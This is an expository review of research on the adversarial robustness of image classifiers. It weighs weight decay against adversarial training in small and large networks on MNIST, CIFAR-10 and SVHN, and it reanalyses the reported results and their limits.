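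Rescaling a trained network's scores doesn't move its decision boundary, just as in the linear case. Galloway and colleagues made the same point about the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit change of input, because some researchers had treated a low constant as protection in itself. Dividing all the scores by 16 lowers the constant by the same factor but leaves every adversarial example where it was. Any benefit has to come from training with smaller scores. If the boundary is curved, no formula like ½‖j − i‖ cos θ guarantees that such training increases the distance to it, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In the first, Tanay and Griffin found that strong weight decay made a small network on MNIST harder to fool, though in their experience it helped less as models became more non-linear.

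A later theoretical result extends part of the tilting argument to networks. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied two-layer networks whose training data all lie in a flat, lower-dimensional subspace of the input space. Because the data don't vary in the remaining directions, standard training never changes the part of the first-layer weights that points in those directions, which keeps its random starting values. The trained network therefore has large gradients in those directions, and a small L2 perturbation away from the data is enough to change its answer. Melamed and colleagues showed that an L2 penalty or smaller starting weights can make the network more robust to such perturbations. The vulnerability here comes from leftover initial weights rather than from fitting noisy images, and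 weight decay helps by shrinking weights that training would otherwise leave unchanged. The result does not cover perturbations within that subspace, where removing weights may also remove what the network needs to tell the classes apart.

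## Did small regularised networks match a large adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10?

In 2018, Galloway and his co-authors twice compared small networks on CIFAR-10 with the Madry network, a large network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. Neither small network matched it at the usual perturbation size of 8. The network in the February paper came within six percentage points and kept a larger share of its accuracy, but they had trained it on images attacked with 20 steps of PGD, so its result doesn't show what weight decay can do without adversarial training. CNN-L2, the network in the April paper, probably had adversarial training too.

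### The February network

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge. The February network had three convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 128 in each of the next two, followed by a layer that turned their output into ten class scores. It had roughly 750,000 weights, or 1.5% as many parameters as the Madry network by Galloway and colleagues' count.

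Galloway and colleagues trained this network with 20 steps of PGD per batch, and applied weight decay with a coefficient of 0.05 to the first and last layers only. Both details are in figure captions, where they are easy to miss. In their conclusion, they recommended small regularised networks as a way to achieve robustness "without relying on data augmentation", their term for methods that include training on attacked images. They did not mention there that their own example had been trained on such images. They may have seen weight decay as more important, because they argued that adversarial training needs a well-regularised network to produce useful adversarial examples.

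The perturbation size in training is unclear. The caption gives it as 0.3, without a scale, and gives the test perturbation as 8/255 ≈ 0.031. On that scale, 0.3 would be 77 levels out of 255, nearly ten times the size in the test. Mądry and colleagues had found that small networks trained against a strong attack can end up giving every image the same class, so 56% clean accuracy after such training would be surprising. On a 0–255 scale, 0.3 would be less than one level of brightness and would hardly matter. The figure could be a slip for 0.03, or could apply to images rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Either would bring it much closer to the usual limit of 8 levels.

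Applying weight decay to only some layers also does not guarantee the small scores through which it is supposed to work. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, halving the weights and biases of one layer and doubling the weights of the next leaves every score unchanged, so training can shrink a penalised layer and enlarge an unpenalised one to compensate. This could have happened in the February network, whose second layer had about 295,000 weights and no penalty.

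Galloway and colleagues found that about 72% of the first-layer filters dropped out, leaving detectors for primary colours and for edges in a few directions. They attributed this to weight decay, but adversarial training may have contributed. They had observed that all but three of the 32 first-layer filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network were close to zero, and in April they wrote that PGD training and weight decay both encourage filters to drop out.

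Under PGD with ε = 8 and 50 steps, the February network kept 72% of its 56% clean accuracy, which gives an accuracy of about 40%. The table's values are slightly more exact because they are calculated from the differences Galloway and colleagues reported between the two networks.

| | February network | Madry network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD steps in training | 20 | 7 |
| Clean accuracy | 55.6% | 87.3% |
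| Robust accuracy (PGD, ε = 8) | 40.2% | 45.8% |
| Retained share | 72% | 52% |
| Correct answers lost to the attack, per 100 test images | 15.4 | 41.5 |

The Madry network's 45.8% comes from an attack with 20 steps, but the difference in steps probably didn't favour the small network, since more steps usually make an attack stronger. Going from 7 to 20 steps lowered the Madry network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and Mądry and colleagues found that changing the settings further made no significant difference.

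### What the retained shares support

The 72% supports Galloway and colleagues' concluding claim that small regularised networks can keep a high percentage of their accuracy under attack. It doesn't support their stronger claim that surplus capacity is a liability for robustness, which would lead one to expect the larger network to classify fewer attacked images correctly. It classified more, and was also far more accurate on clean images.

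The absolute figures do support a more modest point about efficiency. The Madry network had more than 60 times as many parameters, but its robust accuracy was only 5.6 points higher. That might interest anyone who has to run a classifier on a cheap device, although the smaller network also misclassified 44% of ordinary images. In April, Galloway and colleagues added that their earlier small networks came closer to the Madry network than the other defences Athalye and co-authors had tested did. This is less surprising given that the February network was also trained with PGD, the Madry network's main defence.

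Even the comparison of retained shares is uncertain, because the small network kept 72% of a set containing 55.6% of the test images, and the Madry network kept 52% of a much larger set. A fair comparison would measure how many of the images in the small network's set the Madry network classified correctly under attack. The published totals only show that this share lies between just under 3%, if the overlap was as small as possible, and 82% (45.8 out of 55.6), if the set included every image that the Madry network classified correctly under attack. The upper figure would exceed the small network's 72%. The true figure is probably towards the upper end, since images that are easy for one network tend to be easy for another, but Galloway and colleagues did not report it.

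The comparison also cannot separate the effect of size from that of weight decay, because the two networks differed in depth, width, the strength of the weight decay and the details of adversarial training. The Madry network had some weight decay, but much less. Separating the two effects would have required at least a second small network, trained the same way but without weight decay. The April paper includes such a pair.

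### CNN-L2 against the Madry network

Galloway and colleagues used an even smaller network in April. This network, CNN-L2, has convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters and a final layer that produces the scores. It has 184,800 parameters, about a quarter as many as the February network and 0.4% as many as the Madry network. It has no biases or batch normalisation. They chose 32 filters for the first layer because that was roughly the most they could use while keeping the network from memorising training pictures.

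The researchers trained CNN-L2 for 250 passes through the training images, with weight decay of λ = 0.001 on the whole network. They also used label smoothing, which trains the network towards somewhat less than 100% confidence in the right class. They place both methods in the same family because both increase the influence of images that the network already classifies correctly. Any advantage of CNN-L2 over another network could therefore come partly from label smoothing.

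The comparison averaged the nearly identical results of two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained in separate runs of the same procedure. It also included a large network of the same design that had only standard training. The attack was PGD with 20 steps of size 2 from a random start, with ε increased until every network's accuracy fell to chance, at ε = 128.

CNN-L2 was less accurate than the Madry network until ε reached about 40, and more accurate after that. Both did far better than the large network with standard training. Galloway and colleagues plotted these results but did not state CNN-L2's accuracy at ε = 8.

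They did not state CNN-L2's clean accuracy either, so the share of it that CNN-L2 kept under attack can't be calculated from the published figures. The clean accuracy was probably at least 63.1%, which was CNN-L2's accuracy after they randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values in the test images. They did write that the gap between CNN-L2 and the Madry network stayed roughly constant while ε was small. Both networks therefore lost about the same number of percentage points over that range, so whichever started lower kept a smaller share of its accuracy.

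If the gap stayed constant up to ε = 8, CNN-L2 would have lost 41.5 points there, as the Madry network did. A clean accuracy of 65% would have fallen to 23.5%, a retained share of 36%, and one of 75% would have fallen to 33.5%, a retained share of 45%. Both shares are below the Madry network's 52%. This is a rough estimate from a verbal description of a graph, but it suggests that the February network's high retained share did not carry over to CNN-L2.

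### Did CNN-L2 have adversarial training?

On CIFAR-10, the small network with weight decay was probably adversarially trained too, although the title of the April paper, *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, suggests that only the large one was. Galloway and colleagues describe a procedure that uses clean images for the first 50 passes and images attacked with seven steps of PGD at ε = 8 for the remaining 200. The delay was meant to let the network become good enough to generate useful adversarial examples. In the next sentences, they define CNN-L2 and CNN as networks "trained per the above procedure", with and without weight decay.

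Other passages fit this reading. According to the abstract, weight decay and adversarial training can be combined to give one small model that resists several white-box attacks, and CNN-L2 is the only small CIFAR-10 network for which the paper reports several such attacks. The paper also shows the first-layer filters of the network without weight decay, which look rough and highly textured, and attributes the texture to PGD training. That explanation makes sense only if this network had PGD training.

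There is some evidence that CNN and CNN-L2 were not adversarially trained. Galloway and colleagues also wrote that they used adversarial training only "when indicated", for instance by the label "PGD (7–2–8)", and neither network has such a label. The graphs don't settle the question. Galloway's slides, *Adversarial examples are not mysterious, generalization is*, label what seem to be the same curves "CNN-L2 PGD", "WRN PGD" and "WRN-Nat PGD". WRN-Nat is the large network with standard training, so "PGD" in these labels must refer to the attack and not to the training.

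Judging by the paper and the slides, both small networks were probably trained adversarially, but neither source confirms it. If CNN-L2 had only weight decay and label smoothing, it would be a striking example of a small network withstanding PGD without training on attacked images. If it had PGD training, as seems likely, the April paper has no CIFAR-10 result for a small network with weight decay alone, and its only direct comparison of weight decay with adversarial training is on the linear classifiers for 3s and 7s.

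### What weight decay added

Galloway and colleagues left CNN, the network without weight decay, out of their graph of the PGD results but described the difference in words. For ε below 16, CNN was usually 3 to 6 points less accurate than CNN-L2, and the largest gap was 6.8 points at ε = 5. Beyond ε = 16, CNN was more accurate, but accuracy was only about 15%.

This comparison is the best evidence about weight decay in either paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, because the two networks shared an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. If both had PGD training, weight decay added a few points on top of adversarial training in a small network. Galloway and colleagues tried only one value of λ on this pair and did not report how much the results varied between training runs, so part of that gain could be due to chance.

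The gain may also not reflect greater robustness. The gap was about the same size over much of the range below 16, as it would be if weight decay had only made the network a better classifier. For example, if CNN-L2 was four points more accurate on clean images and both networks lost the same number of points to the attack, CNN-L2 would stay four points ahead without being any harder to fool. Comparing the networks' accuracies on clean images would show whether this happened.

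The reversal at ε = 16 doesn't fit the tilting account very well. In that account, strong weight decay somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images and raises it against larger perturbations. Here, weight decay helped against small perturbations but not large ones. Perhaps λ = 0.001 was too weak to produce the trade-off. It is also possible that CNN's scores were larger and partly masked its gradients, so the attack missed more adversarial examples than it did on CNN-L2. Galloway and colleagues did not test either explanation.

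A later experiment comes closer to isolating weight decay, though on a different dataset. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) trained a four-layer network with weight decay (λ = 0.01) and without it on greyscale versions of SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Apparently they did not alter the images further in either case. Clean accuracy was about 90% with weight decay and 94% without. They then attacked 1,000 test images with L2 and L∞ versions of the basic iterative method, a multi-step attack similar to PGD. The network with weight decay lost accuracy more gradually under both attacks, although a strong enough attack reduced each network's accuracy to zero.

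Galloway and colleagues based much of this comparison on how much information a network's answers carry about the true labels, rather than on accuracy. If an attack makes a network call every 3 a 4 and every 4 a 5, all its answers are wrong, but anyone who knows the pattern can work out the true digit. In an attack of this kind, the information fell by about 0.50 bits with weight decay and 0.75 bits without it, then rose to its maximum as the attack grew stronger. They took the rise as a sign that the altered pictures had become legitimate members of the new class. That does not follow, because the information is at its maximum whenever such an attack always succeeds, even if the pictures look unchanged to a person.

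The smaller fall and more gradual decline are still modest evidence that weight decay helps a small network without adversarial training. The gradients of the network without weight decay reportedly vanished before the L2 attack reached full strength. This is consistent with weight decay reducing gradient masking, and the attack may therefore have underestimated that network's weakness.

### The crossover at ε = 40

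Galloway and colleagues found it interesting that their small networks eventually overtook the Madry network. CNN-L2 did so at an ε of about 40, where neither network was much more accurate than guessing, which would give 10%. CNN-L2's accuracy was already down to about 15% at ε = 16 and can hardly have been higher at 40. The Madry network's accuracy must have been about the same at 40, because the two curves cross there.

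The images are also badly distorted by then. With ε = 40, an attacker can raise or lower every pixel value by up to 40 levels, so neighbouring pixels as much as 80 levels apart can become identical. That could erase much of the outline of a brown deer in dry grass. At ε = 128, where the comparison ended, an attacker could turn every image uniformly grey, and giving every image the same label would have been as accurate as using either network.

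The attack is also too limited at large values of ε. Galloway and colleagues describe it as 20 steps of size 2 for every ε, so it can move a pixel at most 40 levels from its random starting point. At ε = 8, that is more than enough to reach any permitted value. At ε = 100, a pixel starts up to 100 levels from its original value and the attacker can then move it only 40 levels in the harmful direction, so much of the change is random noise.

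So the two curves cross at about the perturbation size where the attack's steps become too few or too small to reach the full perturbation allowed. Beyond that point, CNN-L2 may have done better because it tolerates noise well, as it did when pixels were swapped at random, and not because it is harder to attack. A proper test at those sizes would need larger steps or more of them.

Galloway and colleagues tested such large perturbations because they considered the usual limit of 8 arbitrary and wanted to know how a classifier behaves when an attacker ignores it. In the slides, Galloway compares this to fault-tolerant engineering, where performance should get worse in proportion to the size of the disturbance. A classifier that works at ε = 8 and fails completely at ε = 9 would be a poor choice for a system that faces real attackers. Mądry and colleagues found such a sharp drop on MNIST just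 beyond the perturbation size used in training, but reported none on CIFAR-10. Galloway and colleagues described the slopes of CNN-L2 and the Madry network as similar.

They also remarked that the worse a small network fitted clean images, the more gradually its accuracy declined under PGD, and the earlier it overtook the Madry network. They produced such networks by, for instance, using a less effective training algorithm or restricting the values inside the network to two levels. Some of this effect is automatic, because a network that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose. All the networks ended near 10%, so one that started at 87% lost about 77 points over the whole range, and one that started at 50% lost about 40. A program that always answers "frog" would score 10% throughout and not decline at all. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence for strong regularisation, which also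 makes a network underfit, than it might seem.

A gradual decline is therefore useful for choosing between networks with similar clean accuracy, but much less useful when one of them starts 20 or 30 points lower. The same effect may explain part of the difference between the two small networks. The February network had about four times as many parameters as CNN-L2 but probably a lower clean accuracy, so its larger size cannot explain the lower accuracy. Its much higher weight-decay coefficient, or the larger perturbations it may have trained on, could have made it underfit more, which would also have raised its retained share.

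### Replications and stronger attacks

There is no known independent replication of either CIFAR-10 comparison. Some of the same authors ran the SVHN experiment, which does not include the Madry network. No AutoAttack results for the small networks seem to have been published either, so the evidence for their robust accuracy comes from PGD and a few other attacks from 2018.

The February result's main finding would fail if the network's robust accuracy fell from 40% to about 28% or lower. Its retained share would then be no higher than the Madry network's, which is about half, based on the robust accuracy of about 44% that Croce and Hein measured with AutoAttack. More than a quarter of the models they tested scored over ten points below their published figures, so a 12-point fall would not be unheard of. But many of the largest drops came from models with masked gradients, and nothing in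 the published description of the February network suggests masking.

Galloway and colleagues reported that PGD did little more damage to CNN-L2 than the one-step FGSM attack did, whereas on the Madry network the two attacks differed by about ten points at ε = 8. They concluded that CNN-L2 behaves almost linearly near the test images, as one would expect of a network with so few layers. FGSM is the strongest possible L∞ attack on an exactly linear two-class classifier, so if CNN-L2 is close to linear, AutoAttack might find few adversarial examples that PGD had missed. But PGD can also do little better than FGSM when gradients are uninformative and the extra steps achieve nothing. An attack that uses no gradients, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, would distinguish between these explanations.

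## How do small regularised networks fare against attacks that nobody trained for?

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against only one kind of change, an L∞ perturbation of at most 8 levels. A real attacker could also paint over a few pixels or brighten the whole picture, and dead pixels or bad lighting can have similar effects by accident. In the second half of their 2018 case for small networks, Galloway and colleagues argued that adversarial training overfits to its threat model, meaning that it makes a network resist one kind of perturbation up to one size and tends to make it more vulnerable to others. They expected a simple network with weight decay to get worse gradually under all kinds of perturbation, because its training favours none of them.

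They already had one example, the linear classifier that withstood FGSM but failed when they changed about 20 pixels. Their explanation was that adversarial training pushes the classes closer together, so the network has to separate them along directions in which images hardly vary. In the tilting account, small changes do the most damage along those directions.

The CIFAR-10 tests are harder to interpret because CNN-L2 probably had PGD training too. If so, a difference between CNN-L2 and the Madry network would not by itself show that adversarial training overfits.

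### Swapping pixels at random

In one test, Galloway and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pixel values within each image, treating the three colours separately. They averaged the results of three runs, which hardly differed. With 26% of the values swapped, or about 800 of the 3,072, a person can still tell what the picture shows. CNN-L2 classified 63.1% of these images correctly, the Madry network 31.7%, and the Madry network's twin with standard training 15.4%. CNN-L2 was more accurate than the Madry network when more than about 11% of the values were swapped, and more accurate than the twin from about 5%.

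This is the clearest advantage for a small network in the 2018 papers, but the swaps were random, so the test measures tolerance of noise. Nobody searched for the most harmful swaps, and a network that withstands a lot of random noise can still be fooled by a small, well-chosen change.

The result also counts against the claim about overfitting. The Madry network and its twin have the same architecture, but at 26% the one with PGD training was twice as accurate, so L∞ training helped against a disturbance quite unlike an L∞ attack.

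Weight decay probably accounts for some of CNN-L2's lead. The same small network without it did worse at every level of swapping, most clearly below 20% and between 40% and 90%. Architecture may also matter. CNN-L2's first filters cover 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 3 by 3 in a WideResNet, and a smooth filter of the larger size averages out much of the noise.

The later SVHN experiment gives cleaner evidence about weight decay, since Galloway and colleagues apparently used standard training for both small networks. They rotated the house numbers by up to 30 degrees and also warped them with ADef, an attack that bends an image smoothly until the network's answer changes. The network with weight decay again got worse more gradually than the one without. Both networks tolerated random noise much better than any perturbation computed to cause errors. The experiment didn't include an adversarially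 trained network, so it can't show whether weight decay or adversarial training copes better with unfamiliar changes.

### Changing a few pixels on purpose

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is a white-box attack. The attacker picks a wrong class, uses the network's gradients to find the pair of pixel values that would most favour that class, and sets both to the maximum. This repeats until the network predicts the chosen class or the attacker reaches the limit on changed values. Galloway and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes for each of ten images, making 90 attacks.

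| Share of values the attacker may change | Source images | Success against the Madry network | Success against CNN-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 33% | 20% |
| 2% | 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 3% | 10 | 81% | 69% |
| 4% | 10 | 86% | 81% |
| 5% | 10 | 89% | 88% |
| 1% | 100 | 28.4% | 26.9% |

CNN-L2 did better in every row, but ten images is a very small sample. When Galloway and colleagues repeated the 1% test with 100 images, the gap shrank from 13 points to 1.5, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. They did not exclude images that a network misclassified even before the attack, which probably counted slightly against CNN-L2.

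Neither network is robust here. At 5%, the attacker could change about 150 values, but successful attacks needed fewer than 50 on average. The table also understates the danger, because an attacker who would accept any wrong answer needs only one of the nine attempts to work. JSMA is also greedy, so it can miss combinations of pixels that a more thorough search would find.

Galloway and colleagues thought it unlikely that the Madry network would beat CNN-L2 on any L0 attack over a similar range, and invited others to try. The swapping test supports their view for large random changes. The JSMA results show at most a small advantage.

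### Adding a constant to every pixel

In the simplest test, from the February paper, Galloway and colleagues shifted every pixel value up or down by the same amount and clipped the results to the valid range. This mostly changes the background colour, and people can still read a digit on a grey background.

The idea came from the first layer of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Each of its three remaining filters had a single non-zero weight, so the layer only rescaled each pixel and applied a threshold. This defends well against small changes to images that are nearly pure black and white. If the layer outputs zero for any pixel below 0.3, raising a black pixel by 0.2 has no effect, but adding 0.4 to the whole image lifts the entire background over the threshold.

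Galloway and colleagues plotted the results without stating accuracies. They reported that on MNIST the adversarially trained network did worse than its undefended counterpart. They gave no figures for a small network with weight decay, so the test reveals a weakness in adversarial training but doesn't show that small networks with weight decay avoid it.

The weakness is also easy to fix by subtracting each image's average brightness before classifying it, as in the SVHN experiment. This cancels any constant offset added to every pixel, provided no pixel goes out of range. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network standardises its images in a similar way, so an offset can affect it only by turning some pixels fully dark or fully bright.

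### Images grown from noise

A fooling image starts as random noise. The attacker changes it step by step to raise the probability the network gives to a class such as "ship". Galloway and colleagues thought that a robust network should either remain unsure or become confident only once the noise looks like a ship. In February they took 100 steps, and in April they took 50 smaller ones.

| Network | Confidence in its fooling images |
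|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, with and without PGD training | 100% |
| Small MNIST network, weight decay with λ = 0.5 | 35–52% |
| Small MNIST network with 1-bit weights | 46–78% |
| Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, with and without PGD training | 100% |
| February CIFAR-10 network, weight decay and PGD training | 29–54% |
| CNN-L2 (April) | 41–81% |
| The same network without weight decay (April) | 32–63% |

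The large networks were completely confident about images that mostly still looked like noise. The undefended networks were just as confident, so PGD training didn't cause this. The small CIFAR-10 networks were less confident, but weight decay doesn't explain the difference, since CNN-L2 was more confident than its counterpart without weight decay.

Low confidence is weak evidence of robustness, because strong weight decay and label smoothing both tend to shrink a network's scores, and smaller scores alone make it less confident. A program that gave each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every picture would perfectly pass a test that rewards low confidence, even though it couldn't classify anything.

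The appearance of the fooling images is more informative, because it depends on which pixel changes raise a score as well as on how large the scores are. With the small MNIST networks, noise became plausible pen strokes. In the SVHN experiment, Galloway and colleagues kept altering the images until each network was fully confident. All the digits were clearly visible in the images for the network with weight decay, but only some were faintly visible in those for the network without it. When they swapped the two sets of images, the network without weight decay was fully confident about the clear ones, while the network with weight decay was unsure about the noisy ones, with an average gap of only 28 percentage points between its two most probable classes.

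Weight decay seems to make a small network respond to shapes that people recognise, at least for digits. This would be useful in a system that has to reject meaningless inputs. But this finding is only weak evidence about accuracy under attack, because fooling images start far from any real picture, while adversarial examples lie very close to one.

### Which attacks does a defence claim to stop?

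Security researchers can reply that a claim of robustness covers only its stated threat model. An offset of 0.4 on MNIST and heavy pixel swapping both fall outside the threat model that Mądry and colleagues chose, so neither result contradicts their claim.

Galloway and colleagues accepted that where security matters, a model should be judged by its result under the worst attack. For other uses, they suggested choosing the model with the largest total area under its accuracy curves for many kinds of perturbation. That makes more sense for a robot whose camera may develop random faults than for a malware filter, since an attacker will use whichever method works.

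Some recent work supports their complaint about overfitting to the *size* of an attack. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained copies of a ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks of different sizes and tested each copy with 20-step PGD at every size.

| Training | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
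| Standard | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, ε = 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| PGD, ε = 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| One network told the value of ε | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

The copy trained at ε = 8 scores 11 points lower than the best copy on clean images and 6.5 points lower than the best copy at ε = 1. But its score does not suddenly collapse at the other attack sizes, and at ε = 4 it does as well as the copy trained for that size. The network with standard training does collapse. Hou and Liu's own method, in the last row, nearly removes these gaps by giving the network ε as an extra input. These figures assume that the defender knows how large the attack is, although Hou and Liu report that the method also works reasonably well with the wrong value.

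### Training against several kinds of attack

Overfitting to the *kind* of attack can be much worse. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested an L∞-trained ResNet-18 against attacks in three norms. They measured union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack. The L1 attacks could change an image's values by a total of 12 on a 0–1 scale, enough to turn 12 values from black to white.

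| Training | Clean | L∞ (8/255) | L2 (0.5) | L1 (12) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| L∞, then three passes with L1 and L∞ | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

The first row supports the 2018 complaint, since a network that looked robust in its own norm had almost no robustness in another. The second row shows that a little more adversarial training can fix this. Three further passes through the training images raised union accuracy by more than 34 points, while lowering clean accuracy by one point and L∞ accuracy by four.

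L2 accuracy improved even though Croce and Hein used no L2 attacks in those passes. They reason that a linear classifier that resists two changes to an image also resists any mixture of them, such as 30% of one plus 70% of the other, because the effects on its score mix in the same proportions. At these limits, mixtures of the permitted L1 and L∞ changes include every L2 change up to a length of 0.61, which exceeds the usual limit of 0.5. Without the mixtures, the guarantee would cover L2 changes only up to 0.22. Deep networks aren't linear, but the argument seems to hold well enough in practice.

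Later work has raised union accuracy further, mostly with large networks. *RAMP* (2024) reports 53.3% at the same limits for a very large WideResNet pre-trained with extra data. These figures depend heavily on the limits. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.9% for a ResNet-18 with the L∞ limit reduced to 2/255, but 37.5% with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 1.5. Its method adds a penalty on correlated weights to multi-norm training, which raised union accuracy by less than a percentage point. On harder datasets, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialised subnetworks, reports 18.2% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and 39.7% on ImageNet-100.

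### Attacks outside the training set

Testing a network on the same three norms it was trained on doesn't show how it handles attacks that nobody anticipated. *RAMP* also tests CIFAR-10 networks against an L0 attack, fog, snow, warping and other changes that an attacker optimises. A WideResNet with L∞ training classified 19.1% of images correctly under all of these attacks, and one with RAMP's multi-norm training classified 26.1%, so adversarial training gave some protection against new attacks, but not much.

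The same test included a compressed network designed to cope with random corruptions such as blur and noise. It was the most accurate model on those corruptions, at 91.1% against 73.4% for the L∞-trained network, and it also beat that network on the L0 attack, by 74.1% to 55.5%. But its accuracy was 12.6% under adversarial warping and zero under an attack based on JPEG compression. Pixel swapping is much more like the random corruptions than like these two attacks, so we can't predict how CNN-L2 would do against them from its good result on pixel swapping.

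In a much larger comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), bigger networks did consistently better, which contradicts the idea that extra capacity makes networks fit their training attack too narrowly. The study covers 1,440 combinations of pre-trained network, training method and dataset. Every network had adversarial fine-tuning against L∞ attacks at 4/255 only, and the tests added L1 and L2 attacks and 11 types of corruption. Averaged over the six datasets and all the test conditions, including clean images, the best network with 80–90 million parameters was about 66% accurate, and the best with 5–10 million was about 53% accurate. That smaller network still ranked 18th out of 80, ahead of many larger ones.

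None of these newer comparisons includes a small network with strong weight decay and standard training. The smallest networks in the 2025 study have at least 27 times as many parameters as CNN-L2. The standard ResNet-18 in Hou and Liu's table had a weight-decay coefficient of 0.00002, compared with 0.001 for CNN-L2, so its drop to zero is weak evidence about what strong weight decay could do.

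## Does weight decay still help in deeper networks and with batch normalisation?

The best evidence for weight decay so far comes from linear classifiers and networks of about four layers, but modern image classifiers often have dozens of layers, and most use batch normalisation. Researchers have found the benefit harder to get in deeper networks, even though one might expect depth to make weight decay more powerful, since smaller weights in each layer of a plain ReLU network shrink the scores again. Batch normalisation prevents much of this shrinking.

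### From LeNet to a WideResNet

Tanay and Griffin began with LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits. They trained two copies on all ten MNIST digits for 50 passes through the data, one with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1 and the other with 0.0001. The test error was 1.2% with the stronger decay and 1.6% with the weaker. The copy with stronger decay also had smoother filters, and its training and test errors were about equal at the end of training, which suggests little overfitting.

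The weaker setting, a coefficient of 0.0001, amounts to almost no decay. At each training step, weight decay shrinks every weight in proportion to the learning rate times the coefficient. With the learning rate, momentum and batch size used, a coefficient of 0.0001 would shrink a weight that the loss never affects by about half a percent over the whole run, while a coefficient of 0.1 would shrink it by more than 99%.

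To compare robustness, they first adjusted each network's softmax temperature so that both were equally confident on ordinary test images. Otherwise, the network with strong decay could have looked robust just because its scores were small. They then took one image of each digit and altered it until the network read it as the next digit, a 0 as a 1 and so on, with a probability of about 95%. Fooling the network with strong decay took perturbations with a greater Euclidean length, and these perturbations were more meaningful to a person.

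This is a fair comparison, but it covers only ten images and doesn't report accuracy under attack. Strong decay also improved clean accuracy, so LeNet was still in the range where reducing overfitting improves both clean accuracy and robustness. The experiment doesn't show how much clean accuracy LeNet would lose if it were made even more robust.

Tanay and Griffin thought the smaller benefit they saw in more non-linear models might be a superficial problem, which closer control of the scores might solve. It might also be fundamental, because weight decay acts on the gradient at each image, which gives only a straight-line estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. If the boundary is strongly curved, part of it may lie much closer than the estimate, and increasing the estimate would not necessarily move that part away.

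In 2018, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor retrained the WideResNet design of the Madry network with 10 to 100 times its usual weight decay. Its test accuracy stayed below 30%, which is lower than the 45.8% that the Madry network kept even under PGD. They therefore couldn't apply the weight decay they recommended for small networks to the large one.

### How batch normalisation cancels the rescaling

Batch normalisation offers a possible explanation for that failure. Let h be the value that a unit computes for one image, before its ReLU. The layer takes the mean μ and variance σ² of h over the current batch of training images and replaces h by

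h̃ = γ(h − μ)/√(σ² + τ) + β

Here τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns.

Suppose a unit's values for four images are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Halving the weights that feed the unit halves the original values to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The mean and standard deviation halve too, so the normalised values stay the same, apart from the negligible effect of τ.

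Shrinking those weights therefore doesn't shrink the network's scores. In the earlier example of a four-layer network without batch normalisation, halving every weight reduced a score of 4 to 0.25 and raised the loss from 0.018 to 0.576. If batch normalisation follows each of the first three layers, only halving the last layer's weights changes the score, which falls to 2. The loss rises to 0.127, so an image that the network already classifies correctly gains much less influence on training than it does without batch normalisation.

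Weight decay keeps some of its effect with batch normalisation, because networks rarely normalise the final layer. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) makes this point and also mentions earlier findings that weight decay increases the effective learning rate. Halving the weights before a normalised layer leaves the loss unchanged but doubles its gradient with respect to them. The next training step is then twice as long and the weights are half as large, so the step can turn their direction about four times as far. In normalised layers, weight decay therefore acts less like a limit on the function and more like a higher learning rate. Increasing weight decay a hundredfold could make training too unstable to converge, which may be what happened to the WideResNet.

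Galloway and colleagues argue that batch normalisation also harms robustness directly. It forces every unit to have the same mean and variance over a batch, which discards information about how far apart the images were. In a deep linear network with random weights, they followed points from two concentric circles, one for each class, through the layers. With batch normalisation, some points from different classes overlapped by the second layer, and the classes were mixed by the fourteenth. Without batch normalisation, the classes stayed apart at any depth.

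One image's effect on the rest of its batch probably matters less under attack, because trained networks normally use stored averages for μ and σ². But dividing by σ still amplifies any unit that varied little over the training images. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's linear experiments, where rescaling each pixel separately tilted the boundary until tiny perturbations could cross it.

### Enlarged digits

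Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicted that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and so in proportion to an image's width. Galloway and colleagues tested whether this is unavoidable by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 pixels wide to 56, 84 and 112.

They started with a linear classifier for all ten digits and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.1. Without weight decay, its accuracy under attack was 54% at the original image width, about 18% at 56 pixels and about 5% at 84. With weight decay, which they made stronger for larger images, accuracy under attack was 52–54% at every size, and clean accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point.

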